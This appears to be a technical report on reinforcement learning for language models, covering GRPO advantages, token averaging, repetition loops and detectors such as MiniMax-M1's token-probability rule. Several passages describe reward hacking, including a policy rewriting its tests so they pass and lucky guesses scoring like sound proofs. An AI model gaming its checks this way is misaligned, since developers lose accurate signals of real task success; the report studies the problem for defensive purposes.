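# Detecting reward hacking and controlling repetition in reinforcement learning for language models

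## How reinforcement learning trains a language model, and the two failures at issue

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts tasks, a scoring method gives each attempt a number, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers apply it after pre-training, when the model learns to predict ordinary text, and use it mainly to improve the model's mathematics, programming, reasoning and tool use.

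Two failures can spoil a reinforcement learning run. The model can enter a repetition loop, producing the same or nearly the same text until it reaches its output limit. It can also start reward hacking, earning reward without accomplishing what the task's designers wanted.

The *policy* is the language model being trained. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task by the policy, including its reasoning and any tool calls. An *environment* is a task together with its tools, files and scoring method, and the *grader* is whatever turns a rollout into a reward.

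### One training step

Many current training methods are based on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One GRPO training step works as follows.

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts from the task set.
2. The current policy writes several rollouts for each prompt.
3. The grader gives each rollout a reward, usually a single number for the whole text.
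4. The program compares the rewards within each prompt's group and computes an *advantage* for every rollout: how much better or worse it scored than the others on the same prompt.
5. The optimiser changes the weights. Tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) become more probable if they came from a rollout with a positive advantage, and less probable if the advantage was negative.

The updated policy then generates the next batch. Batch sizes vary widely. DeepSeek sampled 64 rollouts per question and made one update per batch. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open-source system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that used 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, 8,192 in total, and made 16 updates per batch. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each.

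GRPO uses groups to make training cheaper. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method, trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how well a rollout will score. GRPO drops that model and instead compares each rollout's reward with the group's average.

### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is a rule, such as a short program that extracts the policy's final answer to a mathematics problem and checks whether it matches the known answer. Even this check needs care because the same number can be written in many ways. DAPO used a language model to rewrite questions so that every answer was an integer. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c.

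For programming tasks, the grader is a test suite. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) gives a detailed account of a production run by the Chinese company MiniMax, which built software tasks from public GitHub repositories and ran the policy's code in an isolated container. The policy received a positive reward only when all the relevant tests passed, and zero or less for compilation errors and failed tests.

Neither matching a reference answer nor running a program can score a short story, so open-ended tasks need a third kind of grader, a model. MiniMax used a *generative reward model*, a language model that writes out or chooses a judgement of the rollout. On creative writing and similar tasks, the reward model compared the policy's output with a reference answer and returned −1, 0 or 1 for worse, similar or better. MiniMax also used a model grader for science questions with right answers, because rule-based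 checks often fail on correct answers with unexpected wording.

All three are stand-ins for what the developer wants. The DAPO team chose a rule because learned reward models are prone to hacking, and that seems right for maths problems with integer answers. But rules are imperfect too. MiniMax removed true/false questions from its mathematics set because a random guess can pass them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker that looks only at final answers gives a lucky guess with an invented derivation the same score as a sound proof. Many recipes also add a small reward for correct formatting, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if this reward is too strong, the policy can learn perfect formatting around wrong reasoning.

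### The group-relative advantage

The formula for the advantage is short:

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

R is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all the rewards in its group. If two of eight rollouts on a prompt earn 1 and the other six earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each success then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero.

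The standard deviation here divides by the number of rollouts, as in *TreeAdv* (2026). Code that divides by seven instead gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54, which changes only their size. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 leaves the advantages unchanged, because the formula removes any fixed offset or scale.

If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, the formula gives each an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The formula also reinforces rare successes more strongly. Each success gets an advantage of +1 when four of the eight rollouts succeed, and +2.65 when only one does. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this as a bias, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Khatri and colleagues compared three ways of normalising, including leaving the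 division out, and found similar performance, so the bias may do little harm on ordinary mathematics. It looks more worrying on a task that is too hard to solve honestly, where the one success in eight may well be an exploit.

### Averaging, the output limit and clipping

Each rollout has a single advantage, but the update acts on tokens, so every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. The program then has to average over rollouts of very different lengths. *ARLArena* (2026) describes the usual choices. *Per-rollout* averaging averages over the tokens in each rollout, then across rollouts, so every rollout counts equally. *Per-token* averaging pools all the tokens, so a rollout counts in proportion to its length.

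Suppose seven of the eight rollouts are 1,000 tokens each and the eighth is a failed rollout that loops for 20,000 tokens. The looping rollout gets 12.5% of the weight under per-rollout averaging, but about 74% (20,000 of 27,000 tokens) under per-token averaging.

Both per-rollout and per-token averaging have caused problems in practice. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* shows that per-rollout averaging penalises each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one, which encourages longer wrong answers. The DAPO team found that very long samples often contained gibberish and repeated words, which per-rollout averaging did too little to discourage. After switching to per-token averaging, the team's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 41 to 42, and it reported steadier training. MiniMax also trained with a per-token loss, but found that failed rollouts lengthened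 faster than successful ones, so large negative gradients built up in the later parts of the text. Khatri and colleagues got the best results from pooling tokens within each prompt and then averaging across prompts. But when they restored per-rollout averaging to their finished recipe in a run of 16,000 GPU-hours, the estimated ceiling on the pass rate changed by less than their margin of error. The choice therefore hardly affects the final score in a recipe that is already stable, though its effect may differ when loops are common.

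The *output limit* is the largest number of tokens a rollout may use. Generation stops when the policy produces an end-of-text token or reaches this limit. DeepSeek's limit in 2024 was 1,024 tokens, DAPO's was 20,480, and MiniMax raised its limit in stages from 40,000 to 80,000. A rollout that hits the limit in the middle of its reasoning usually contains no final answer, so a rule grader scores it as a failure regardless of the quality of the reasoning. In the controlled experiments in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the reasoning of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters grew longer during training until it reached a 16,000-token window, and their training accuracy fell because so many attempts no longer fitted.

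*Clipping* limits the updates. After the first update on a batch, the policy differs slightly from the model that generated the rollouts, so the program tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. GRPO uses PPO's rule, under which a token stops contributing to the update once its ratio has moved past a set range in the direction the advantage favours. The DAPO team calculated that, with the common range of 0.8 to 1.2, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops it, while a token at 0.9 has no effective upper limit. MiniMax found that this rule removed the contribution of rare but useful words such as "Wait" and "However", where reasoning changes direction. Its variant, CISPO, caps the ratio used as a weight and keeps every token's gradient, and the company was still using it in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

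Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy, whether or not the reward was deserved. Early recipes also penalized the policy for drifting away from a fixed reference copy of the model, but DAPO and MiniMax-M1 both left this penalty out. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* gives the usual reason: the penalty keeps the policy in the region where a learned reward model is accurate, and a rule's accuracy isn't limited to such a region. That argument is fair for integer answers, but it does not apply to model graders, which MiniMax used in the same run.

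### How the two failures differ

A *repetition loop* is a stretch of output in which the model keeps repeating the same or nearly the same text. It usually earns no reward. In the group of eight above, a loop gets −0.58, the same as an honest attempt with a mistake in the last line, so the reward gives the policy no reason to loop. Loops are still harmful because they occupy hardware until they reach the length limit and, under per-token averaging, can dominate the update. MiniMax reports that the large gradients from long repetitive responses threatened the stability of its model, and it began cutting off rollouts after 3,000 consecutive tokens of very high probability. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) reports excessive repetition in about 10% of generations in its preliminary experiments.

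Wang and colleagues describe *reward hacking* in terms of the true objective, which nobody can measure directly, and the proxy reward, which the grader computes. Hacking occurs when training moves probability towards outputs that score well on the proxy but badly on the objective. They also cite a stricter definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which optimising the proxy must lower the policy's expected true performance. The stricter definition suits theory, but someone reading rollouts needs the looser one, because a policy can hack some tasks while improving on the rest.

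One of the two successes among the eight rollouts might have solved the programming task, while the other might have rewritten the tests so that they would pass. The first would be an *honest pass*, a rollout that passes the grader by solving the task as intended. The grader gave both a 1, so both get +1.73, and the optimiser would make rewriting the tests more likely by the same rule that makes good code more likely.

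*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) shows this happening in a controlled coding setup where the policy could alter its tests. Hacking appeared during ordinary training without prompting. The policy's first attempts to rewrite the tests failed, and it went back to solving the problems. Later its rewrites worked, and hacking rebounded. Because the setup was a deliberate stress test, the results show how the mechanism works but provide little evidence of how often it occurs in production training.

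Training can reinforce an exploit only after the model has tried it. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by rewarding models for producing a harmless target, a line from a film. A model that already produced the line about 3.5% of the time eventually learned to do so reliably, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. These were toy tasks and the models differed in size, but the same reasoning should apply to hacks, because a policy that never tries to edit a test file gets no reward for it.

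The two failures also move the average reward in opposite directions. Loops lower it, so an engineer watching the reward curve sees that something is wrong, while a hack raises it. If every rollout on a prompt comes to use the hack, all the rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero and that prompt produces no gradient to move the policy away from the hack.

The two failures occur together when a grader rewards padded or repeated text. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* has the clearest example. Its reward function penalised short wrong answers more than long ones, to encourage the model to keep thinking about problems it had not solved. With enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. A penalty on repeated word sequences reduced the problem. *Gazal-R1* (2025), on a medical reasoning model, reports the same behaviour under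 a length-based reward and a similar remedy. In both cases the developers had added the length term themselves, which fits a remark in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) that each extra reward component gives the policy one more thing to exploit. A model grader can cause the same problem without an explicit length term if it happens to score longer answers higher.

### What stability means

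In this report, a training run is stable if its gradients stay bounded, its output stays coherent, and its reward continues to track task success. Engineers often use the word for any run whose loss and gradients stay within normal ranges, but that definition doesn't account for both failures.

The training program can log the size of the gradients at every step, but coherence is harder to quantify. When MiniMax extended its output limit, the later parts of long rollouts degraded into garbled text, and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, rose at the same time. Text that repeats in a tight loop has very low perplexity, because the model gives each token a probability close to 1, so an alarm set only for high perplexity would miss it.

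The last condition needs a *held-out measure*, which measures real task success and is never used as reward. Khatri and colleagues tracked the pass rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training, which guards well against memorised answers. But new problems alone don't provide a held-out measure, because if the training grader also scores them, an exploit that passes in training will pass there too, and the validation curve will rise along with the reward.

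## Why generation falls into loops, and how to detect and stop one

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token's probability depends on all the text before it, including what the model has just written. Once a sentence has appeared twice, a third copy becomes more likely than the second was. After enough copies, every token in the sentence is nearly certain, and the model usually keeps repeating it until it reaches the output limit.

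### How each repetition raises the chance of the next

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, gave an early quantitative account of this effect. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then tested it on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. They repeated each sentence or string 100 times in the model's input and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off.

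Xu and colleagues call this *self-reinforcement*. It occurred even with the random strings, so the repeated text doesn't have to make sense. When a sentence's initial probability was high, its probability rose faster and reached a high value after only a few copies. This is a problem for generated text, because a model mostly generates sentences to which it gives a high probability.

They attribute this to a shortcut the model has learned. Names and set phrases recur in long documents, so when a few words reappear, the word that followed them before is a good guess. Human writers rarely repeat a whole sentence straight away (0.02% in the Wikipedia corpus), but the model applies the shortcut to whole sentences too.

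They also tried to train the tendency out of the model. Their method, DITTO, fine-tunes the model on artificially repeated sentences, with a loss that pushes each token's probability down to a fixed fraction of its value in the previous copy. Repetition fell and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the benefit would survive a long reinforcement learning run.

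The same loop can also arise in more than one way inside the model. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) had the open Pythia models continue 16,000 sentence openings, always choosing the most likely token. The output became repetitive in 82% of cases. They then put each repeated passage twice in a new prompt, so that the model would produce the same loop by copying a visible pattern.

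In the natural loops, the probability of the repeated tokens was high from the first cycle. In the copying loops, it started much lower and climbed steeply over the next few cycles. Mahaut and Franzon also examined the attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information from earlier text to the current position. Two heads in the 1.4-billion-parameter model supported both kinds of loop. Nearly all heads contributed a little to natural loops, while a few worked against the repetition in copying loops. The 82% figure applies only when the model always chooses the most likely token, which doesn't happen in reinforcement learning. Both kinds of loop end in near-certain tokens, which is useful for detection, though copying loops take longer to reach that point.

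### Why a loop rarely ends by itself

In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) extended the measurements to 200 copies and to eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They report log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which keep growing as a probability p approaches 1. After 200 copies, the median log-odds ranged from 6 to 18 across models, equivalent to token probabilities of 0.9975 and 0.99999998.

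Small differences at this end of the scale have a large effect on how long a loop lasts. While the model stays in the loop, the loop fixes its context completely, so the chance of one more copy is the product of that copy's token probabilities. If this product, Q, stays constant, the expected number of further copies is Q / (1 − Q). Take a sentence of 20 tokens:

- At a probability of 0.99 per token, Q is about 0.82, and the model writes 4.5 more copies on average.
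- At 0.999, it writes about 50 more copies, or 1,000 tokens.
- At 0.9999, it writes about 500 more copies, or 10,000 tokens.

These figures assume that the program samples from the model's full distribution. Many deployed systems use *top-p sampling*, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of p. If p is 0.9 and the next token of the loop has a probability of 0.9 or more, the program discards every alternative. Chen and Wang call such a position *locked*. When every position in the repeated passage is locked, the loop can't end before the output limit. In their tests on 150 repeated passages, top-p sampling at 0.9 locked between 71% and 100% of them, depending on the model, while sampling from the full distribution locked none.

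A *temperature* below 1 sharpens the distribution, which makes locking even easier. With a temperature of 0.7 applied before top-p sampling, a probability of 0.823 is enough to lock a position.

Training programs usually sample from the full distribution at a temperature of 1, which prevents locks but not long loops. Chen and Wang ran 360 generations of structured output, such as JSON records, tables and logs, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. At a temperature of 1 without truncation, Qwen3-4B looped to the limit 24 times and Llama-3.1-8B never did. At 0.6, also without truncation, Qwen did so 53 times and Llama 40 times. Loops are more common in structured output than in prose. Under the developers' recommended settings, 21% of Qwen's structured generations contained a loop, and none of its prose generations did.

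Loops are much easier to prevent at the start than to escape later. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 texts with a Llama model, found the point where each loop began, replaced the first two tokens there with likely alternatives, and let the model continue. The share of repetitive texts fell from 5.9% to 0.7% under top-p sampling, and from 26.6% to 10.8% when the program always chose the most likely token.

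They express the difference between entering and remaining in a loop as a bound:

P(long loop) ≤ R × ρ^ℓ

R is the chance of entering a loop, ρ is the highest chance of staying in it for one more step, and ℓ is the number of steps a loop must last to count as long. Halving R halves the bound. Lowering ρ from 0.99 to 0.98 over 100 steps reduces the second factor from 0.37 to 0.13, so a small increase in the chance of escape lowers the bound more than halving R does.

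Lee and colleagues mainly studied pruning, which shrinks a model by removing parts of it. Their pruned models looped in 12% to 15% of sampled texts even after fine-tuning. Their onset experiment is less useful for fixing loops during generation, because nobody can detect a loop until the model has generated part of it. A training program could go back and change the loop's first tokens, but the result would no longer be a sample from the policy. It is simpler to detect the loop and stop generating.

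### Matching repeated text

The most direct detector looks for identical tokens. Chen and Wang count a loop when a span of 4 to 400 tokens occurs at least five times in a row and the repetitions together cover at least 60 tokens.

A training program can apply a rule like this while the model generates text. For every span length L, it counts how many consecutive tokens have matched the token L positions earlier. When the count reaches 4L, the span has occurred five times in a row. This takes about 400 integer comparisons per token, which is negligible compared with running the model.

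The count misses loops whose text varies. If the model numbers its steps, changes a variable name or alternates between "Wait" and "Hmm", the count goes back to zero.

Lee and colleagues used a more tolerant measure called *coverage*, the share of the output that consists of its most frequent n-gram (a run of n tokens). The copies don't have to be adjacent, so some text can change between them. But coverage works better on short, finished texts than on long rollouts in progress. If a rollout begins to loop after 5,000 tokens, even a pattern that fills all the text from then on won't make up half of the output until token 10,000. Measuring only the latest few thousand tokens would fix this. The choice of n matters too, because a 4-gram that occurs once in each copy of a 20-token sentence covers only a fifth of the text, however long the loop runs.

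A simpler method compares blocks of characters. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *x1*, used one to save computation while testing multilingual reasoning models with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Their algorithm does the following after each new token:

1. It decodes everything the model has generated since the prompt into ordinary text.
2. If the text is shorter than 2B characters, where B is the chosen block size, generation continues.
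3. Otherwise it takes the last B characters.
4. It searches for that block in the text before it, and stops generation if the block occurs anywhere.

This check can stop a loop very quickly. With a 200-character block and an 80-character repeated sentence, generation stops after about 440 characters of looping, or roughly 110 tokens.

The rule detects loops quickly because it needs only one earlier occurrence of a block, but this also makes false alarms likely. A policy that prints a corrected program with most lines unchanged, or quotes the same paragraph twice, would trigger it. Larger blocks make false alarms rarer, but then a loop that changes one character per block escapes detection. The algorithm as written also decodes and searches the whole output after every token, so the total work grows with the square of the output's length. Checking every 100 tokens would remove most of that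 work.

Ye and colleagues applied the rule when testing finished models, where a false alarm spoils one answer. In training, a false alarm would also make the policy learn from an attempt that the program had wrongly cut short.

### Compression ratio

Compression software can find repetition without a fixed span or block size. The zlib library replaces any string that has occurred in the previous 32 kilobytes with a short reference to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks far more than ordinary text.

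In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) used compression to detect repetition in long rollouts. They divided the size of the last 10,000 characters by their zlib-compressed size and marked the rollout as repetitive if the ratio was above 10. Rollouts too short for the test never counted as repetitive.

Compressing 10,000 characters takes well under a millisecond on an ordinary processor, so a training program could run the test every few hundred tokens, though Luo and colleagues used it only as a measurement. Small changes between copies affect this test less than they affect exact matching, because zlib can still refer back to the unchanged parts.

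The rule is slow to react, however. If zlib reduces ordinary reasoning to 40% of its size, the ratio can't pass 10 until the loop fills at least 7,500 of the 10,000 characters, or nearly 1,900 tokens at four characters each. At that rate, the rule also misses any loop whose repeated passage is longer than 2,500 characters, because the first copy alone compresses to more than the 1,000 bytes that a ratio of 10 allows. The rule can also raise false alarms, because a long table of zeros or a log with thousands of similar lines can compress just as well as a loop, even when the task calls for such output.

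Luo and colleagues studied *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model generates the rollouts and a stronger teacher model scores every token. A token's advantage is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's. They trained three student-teacher pairs on mathematics, and all three runs collapsed in the same way.

At first, accuracy improved and almost no rollouts were repetitive. Then, within about 30 training steps, the share of rollouts that reached the length limit rose to nearly 1, from about 0.5 for the smaller student and about 0.23 for the larger one. The share that the zlib rule marked as repetitive rose from near zero to between 0.3 and 0.6. Accuracy on separate test problems dropped sharply at almost the same step.

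Repeated tokens had received larger advantages than other tokens from the start, but there were too few of them to matter. After the collapse they made up about 30% of all tokens, and their average advantages were four to nine times as large as those of other tokens. This is probably because the teacher is a language model too, so repeated text raises its probabilities just as it raises the student's. The student's loops then scored well, so training made them more common in the next batch.

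This feedback doesn't carry over directly to GRPO with a rule grader, where a loop normally gets a negative advantage. Luo and colleagues describe the mechanism as specific to distillation. But adding a teacher's token scores to a reinforcement learning run could reward the loops that the grader penalises.

The experiment also shows that the share of rollouts that hit the limit is a poor substitute for a loop detector. While training was still healthy, half of the smaller student's rollouts hit the limit, and hardly any were repetitive. After the collapse, nearly all rollouts hit the limit, but between 40% and 70% of them didn't meet the zlib rule. The zlib figure is probably an undercount, since some of the other long rollouts may have contained loops that started too late or varied too much to compress tenfold.

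Luo and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding complete worked solutions to each batch and penalising drift from a reference model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter student, plain distillation reached 28.0% average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The drift penalty alone raised this to 29.7%, and using both methods raised it to 35.7%. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the worked solutions, which guaranteed that some of the training text finished properly.

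### Token probability and the MiniMax-M1 rule

A detector can also look for loops in the model's *logits* instead of its text. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives candidate tokens before converting them to probabilities. An early example came with Nougat, a model that Meta released in 2023 to transcribe scientific papers from page images. At each step, its program recorded the highest logit. It then measured how much this value varied over a sliding window and treated a lasting drop in variation as the sign of a loop. The calculation takes little compute, but logits have no common scale across models, so the threshold must be tuned for each model.

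Probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, which makes a threshold easier to interpret. MiniMax used them in its M1 training run, which it described in June 2025. The rule is:

Stop generating when 3,000 consecutive tokens each have a probability above 0.99.

The program needs only one counter per rollout. It adds one to the counter when the token it just sampled had a probability above 0.99, and otherwise resets the counter to zero. The model already calculated that probability to sample the token, so the check adds almost no computation.

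MiniMax developed the rule after finding that complex prompts could cause extremely long, repetitive responses. It rejected simple string matching because the repetition took too many forms. But in all the loops, the probability of each token rose sharply once the model had entered the cycle, the effect that Xu and colleagues measured in 2022.

Looking for high token probabilities works well for loops that change in a predictable way. If a model writes "Checking case 41", then "Checking case 42", and so on, exact matching fails because the number changes each time. But the next number is easy to predict, so every token can still have a probability above 0.99.

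MiniMax said it stopped loops early instead of penalising them because a penalty in the reward arrives only after the model has written the whole text. By then the program has already used the computation, and the repeated tokens enter the update with their large gradients. According to MiniMax, early truncation prevented the resulting instability and increased generation throughput. This is the developer's own account of a production run, with no controlled comparison to show how much of the improvement came from this rule.

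When the company extended M1's output limit, it used the same kind of detection, along with changes to the loss and tighter clipping. It also cut back the synthetic reasoning tasks in its training data. The model's outputs on those tasks often became repetitive and uniform, and continued training on them harmed its overall performance. Cutting back such tasks can reduce how often loops begin, while detection limits the damage from each loop.

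The rule depends on accurate probabilities. MiniMax found that its generation and training software initially calculated different probabilities for the same tokens when running M1, with a correlation of only about 0.9. Calculating the output layer at higher numerical precision raised the correlation to about 0.99. If such a mismatch remains, a probability threshold of 0.99 may be unreliable, because errors could break up a real run of near-certain tokens or create a false one.

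### What the 3,000-token rule saves, and where it fails

Suppose a loop begins at token 5,000 and the output limit is 40,000. If the token probabilities pass 0.99 immediately, the rule stops the rollout at token 8,000 and saves 32,000 tokens, or 80% of the limit. In practice, the rule stops the rollout a little later, because it takes some copies for every token to become that probable. Chen and Wang found that it took between 5 and 71 copies, depending on the model, before every token in half of their test sentences reached even 0.9.

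Treating each token as independent gives a simple estimate of the chance of a false alarm. If 90% of the tokens in normal writing have a probability above 0.99, the chance that 3,000 in a row all exceed that threshold from a given starting point is 0.9^3000, or about 10^−137. If 99% of tokens exceed it, the chance is still only about 8 × 10^−14.

Verbatim copying can also produce a qualifying run. If 99.9% of copied tokens exceed the threshold, the chance that 3,000 tokens in a row do so from a given starting point is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A longer copy has more possible starting points, so a copy of 6,000 tokens has about a 20% chance of containing at least one qualifying run.

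Real tokens aren't independent. Near-certain ones cluster in copied code, boilerplate and long quotations, so long runs are probably more common than these figures suggest. The risk is greatest in tasks such as programming, where a policy may write out a large file again after changing a few lines. In mathematics, few honest solutions contain 3,000 tokens of exact copying.

By the same calculation, a much shorter run would be a poor tradeoff. Cutting after 1,000 tokens instead of 3,000 would save another 2,000 tokens in the example above, about 6% more, but at 99.9%, the chance of a false alarm from a given starting point would rise from 5% to 37%.

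The rule also misses loops that contain uncertain tokens, because a single token with probability at or below 0.99 restarts the count. If a 20-token sentence has one position where two words have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the count never reaches 20, however many times the sentence recurs. A compression test could still catch this loop, because most of each copy stays the same. Using both tests would cover more cases but add a second source of false alarms.

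Exact loops are less of a problem when the program samples from the full distribution. To have even a 50% chance of lasting 3,000 tokens, an exact loop needs token probabilities averaging about 0.9998, well above the threshold. Top-p sampling lets loops last at lower probabilities. At a setting of 0.9, a token with an original probability of 0.95 becomes the only choice, so the loop can continue forever while the original probability keeps resetting the counter.

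Using the probabilities after top-p sampling would catch that loop, because the program raises the token's probability to 1. It would also count every other token with an original probability of 0.9 or more, so false alarms would become more common. Anyone copying MiniMax's rule therefore has to know whether the generation software reports probabilities from before or after top-p sampling.

### Why repetition penalties fit training poorly

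Software for serving finished models usually includes settings that make repetition less likely. Before sampling, a *repetition penalty* lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. A *presence penalty* subtracts a fixed amount from those logits, and a *frequency penalty* subtracts more each time the token recurs.

Whether a penalty can break a loop depends on whether it keeps growing. Subtracting a fixed amount only raises the probability at which a position locks. Under top-p sampling at 0.9, a penalty of 1 guarantees a lock only from 0.961 instead of 0.9, and a penalty of 3 only from 0.9945. Many loops pass both levels. Chen and Wang calculated how many of their 150 repeated passages stayed locked under each type of penalty:

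| Penalty | How it grows | Share of passages still locked, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Presence penalty of 1 | Stays fixed | 19–100% |
| Frequency penalty of 0.5, counting the last 64 tokens | Grows with the count, up to a cap | 15–99% |
| Frequency penalty, counting the whole context | Keeps growing | 0% |
| DRY | Grows exponentially with the length of the match, with exceptions | 0–2% |

DRY, short for "don't repeat yourself", is a penalty that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann introduced in 2024 and that many people use when running models on their own computers. It penalises a token for extending a stretch of text that has occurred before. If the matching stretch before the token is M tokens long, the penalty is:

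0.8 × 1.75^(M − 2)

This default setting applies once M is at least 2. The penalty is about 4.3 for a match of 5 tokens and about 13.1 for a match of 7.

To protect formatting, DRY treats newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks as *sequence breakers*. It never penalises them, and a match can't extend across them. In a JSON record, quotation marks and colons occur every few tokens, so matches stay short and the penalty stays small.

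Chen and Wang tested how the spacing of sequence breakers affects DRY by inserting colons at different intervals into repeated text. With six ordinary tokens between breakers, 61% of the locked passages stayed locked under DRY, compared with only 0.2% with eight. In free generation on six models, all 199 loops that occurred despite DRY had at most seven tokens between breakers.

One proposed addition to DRY is a penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred and ignores DRY's sequence breakers. In 1,800 structured generations on five models, adding this penalty to DRY reduced the number that looped until they reached the length limit from 150 to zero.

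DRY also lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, because derivations often reuse the same expressions. When Chen and Wang used their count-based penalty alone, accuracy returned to normal, and only one of the 1,800 structured generations looped until it reached the limit. Neither version handles deliberate repetition well. When the user asked for a text to be repeated verbatim, DRY reduced the success rate from above 90% to about 10%, with or without the added penalty. The count-based penalty alone recovered about half of the loss on a stricter copying test.

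Those drawbacks may be acceptable in a finished product. A penalty causes a more basic problem in training. It changes the distribution the program samples from, but the update assumes that the rollouts came from the policy.

Suppose the next token of a loop has a probability of 0.999 and the program applies a penalty of 7.5 to it. Its probability falls to about 0.36, and the combined probability of the alternatives rises from 0.001 to about 0.64. The sampler now chooses an alternative 644 times as often as it would under the policy alone.

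If the program records the original probabilities, it treats tokens chosen under the penalty as the policy's own choices, and the update is badly biased. If it records the penalised probabilities, the ratio of new to old probability for an alternative to the repeated token starts at about 0.0016. GRPO multiplies the advantage by this ratio, so a positive advantage shrinks to almost nothing. If the advantage is negative, clipping removes the token from the update. So even when a rollout escapes the loop and solves the problem, the policy learns almost nothing about how to escape.

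A developer could avoid the mismatch by applying the same penalty when calculating the new probabilities, so that the penalised sampler is the policy being trained. But the developer would then have to serve the model with the penalty too, and accept its effect on accuracy and copying. A model trained this way may also loop badly without the penalty, because it rarely looped during training and so rarely received a low reward for looping.

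Early truncation doesn't create this mismatch, because every token before the cut still comes from the policy's own distribution.

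## How to score and weight a rollout that was cut off

A rollout can stop early because it reached the output limit or because a repetition detector fired. Either way it usually has no final answer, and the training program still has to decide how it should affect the update. There are four main options, which developers often combine:

- **Score it as a failure.** This discourages loops, but it also discourages sound reasoning that ran out of room.
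- **Mask it**, so that it has no effect on the update. This protects unfinished reasoning but removes the pressure against looping.
- **Subtract a penalty that grows with length.** The policy then gets a graded signal before it reaches the limit, but long correct answers lose reward too.
- **Subtract a penalty for the repeated text itself.** This targets loops directly, if the program can tell a loop from useful repetition.

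### One group of eight, worked through

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a problem. One succeeds in 4,000 tokens, six fail in 2,000 tokens each, and one loops until it reaches the limit of 40,000 tokens. The eight attempts contain 56,000 tokens in total, and the loop accounts for 71% of them. If a detector stops the loop at 8,000 tokens, the total falls to 24,000 and the loop's share falls to 33%.

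Counting the loop as a failure means that one rollout in eight succeeded. Leaving it out of the group makes that one in seven, which changes the advantages slightly:

| Treatment of the loop | Loop's share of tokens | Advantage of the success | Advantage of each short failure | Advantage of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, 40,000 tokens | 71% | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Failure, stopped at 8,000 tokens | 33% | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
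| Left out of the group | 0% | +2.45 | −0.41 | none |

The token counts matter much more here than the advantages, because under a per-token loss a long loop reduces the weight of every other token in the group. Stopping the loop at 8,000 tokens makes each token of the successful solution count 2.3 times as much. Averaging over a whole batch dilutes the effect of a single loop, but not if one rollout in every group loops.

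The choice of treatment matters more on an easier prompt. If seven rollouts succeed and one loops, counting the loop as a failure gives it an advantage of −2.65. If the program leaves the loop out, the seven remaining rewards are equal, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The update then doesn't discourage the loop, even though the policy can clearly solve the problem and could have avoided looping.

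A program can also mask the loop's tokens but keep its reward in the group's mean and standard deviation. The other rollouts then keep the advantages they had when the loop counted as a failure. On the easier prompt, the seven successes would each get +0.38, so the policy would learn from them, but still not directly from the loop.

### The collapse in MiniMax-M1

As MiniMax raised M1's output limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, failed rollouts grew longer faster than successful ones and often reached the limit first. Large negative gradients accumulated in the later parts of the text, which became garbled. *MiniMax-M1* reports that this happened late in training at each new limit and attributes it to the combination of GRPO's advantage normalisation and a per-token loss.

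In the group of eight, only the looping rollout is still running after token 4,000, so every later token has a negative advantage. The update makes those tokens less probable, but no successful rollout is long enough to reinforce alternatives at those positions. Some of the lost probability may go to tokens that make no sense in context, which would explain the garbled text. MiniMax's account fits this explanation, but the company reports no experiment that isolates the cause.

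It made three changes:

1. It stopped loops early with its token-probability rule, so that they no longer filled the output window.
2. It combined a per-rollout loss with per-token normalisation, to reduce the imbalance between failed and successful rollouts.
3. It lowered the gradient-clipping threshold, which limits the size of the whole gradient, and the upper cap on CISPO's token weights.

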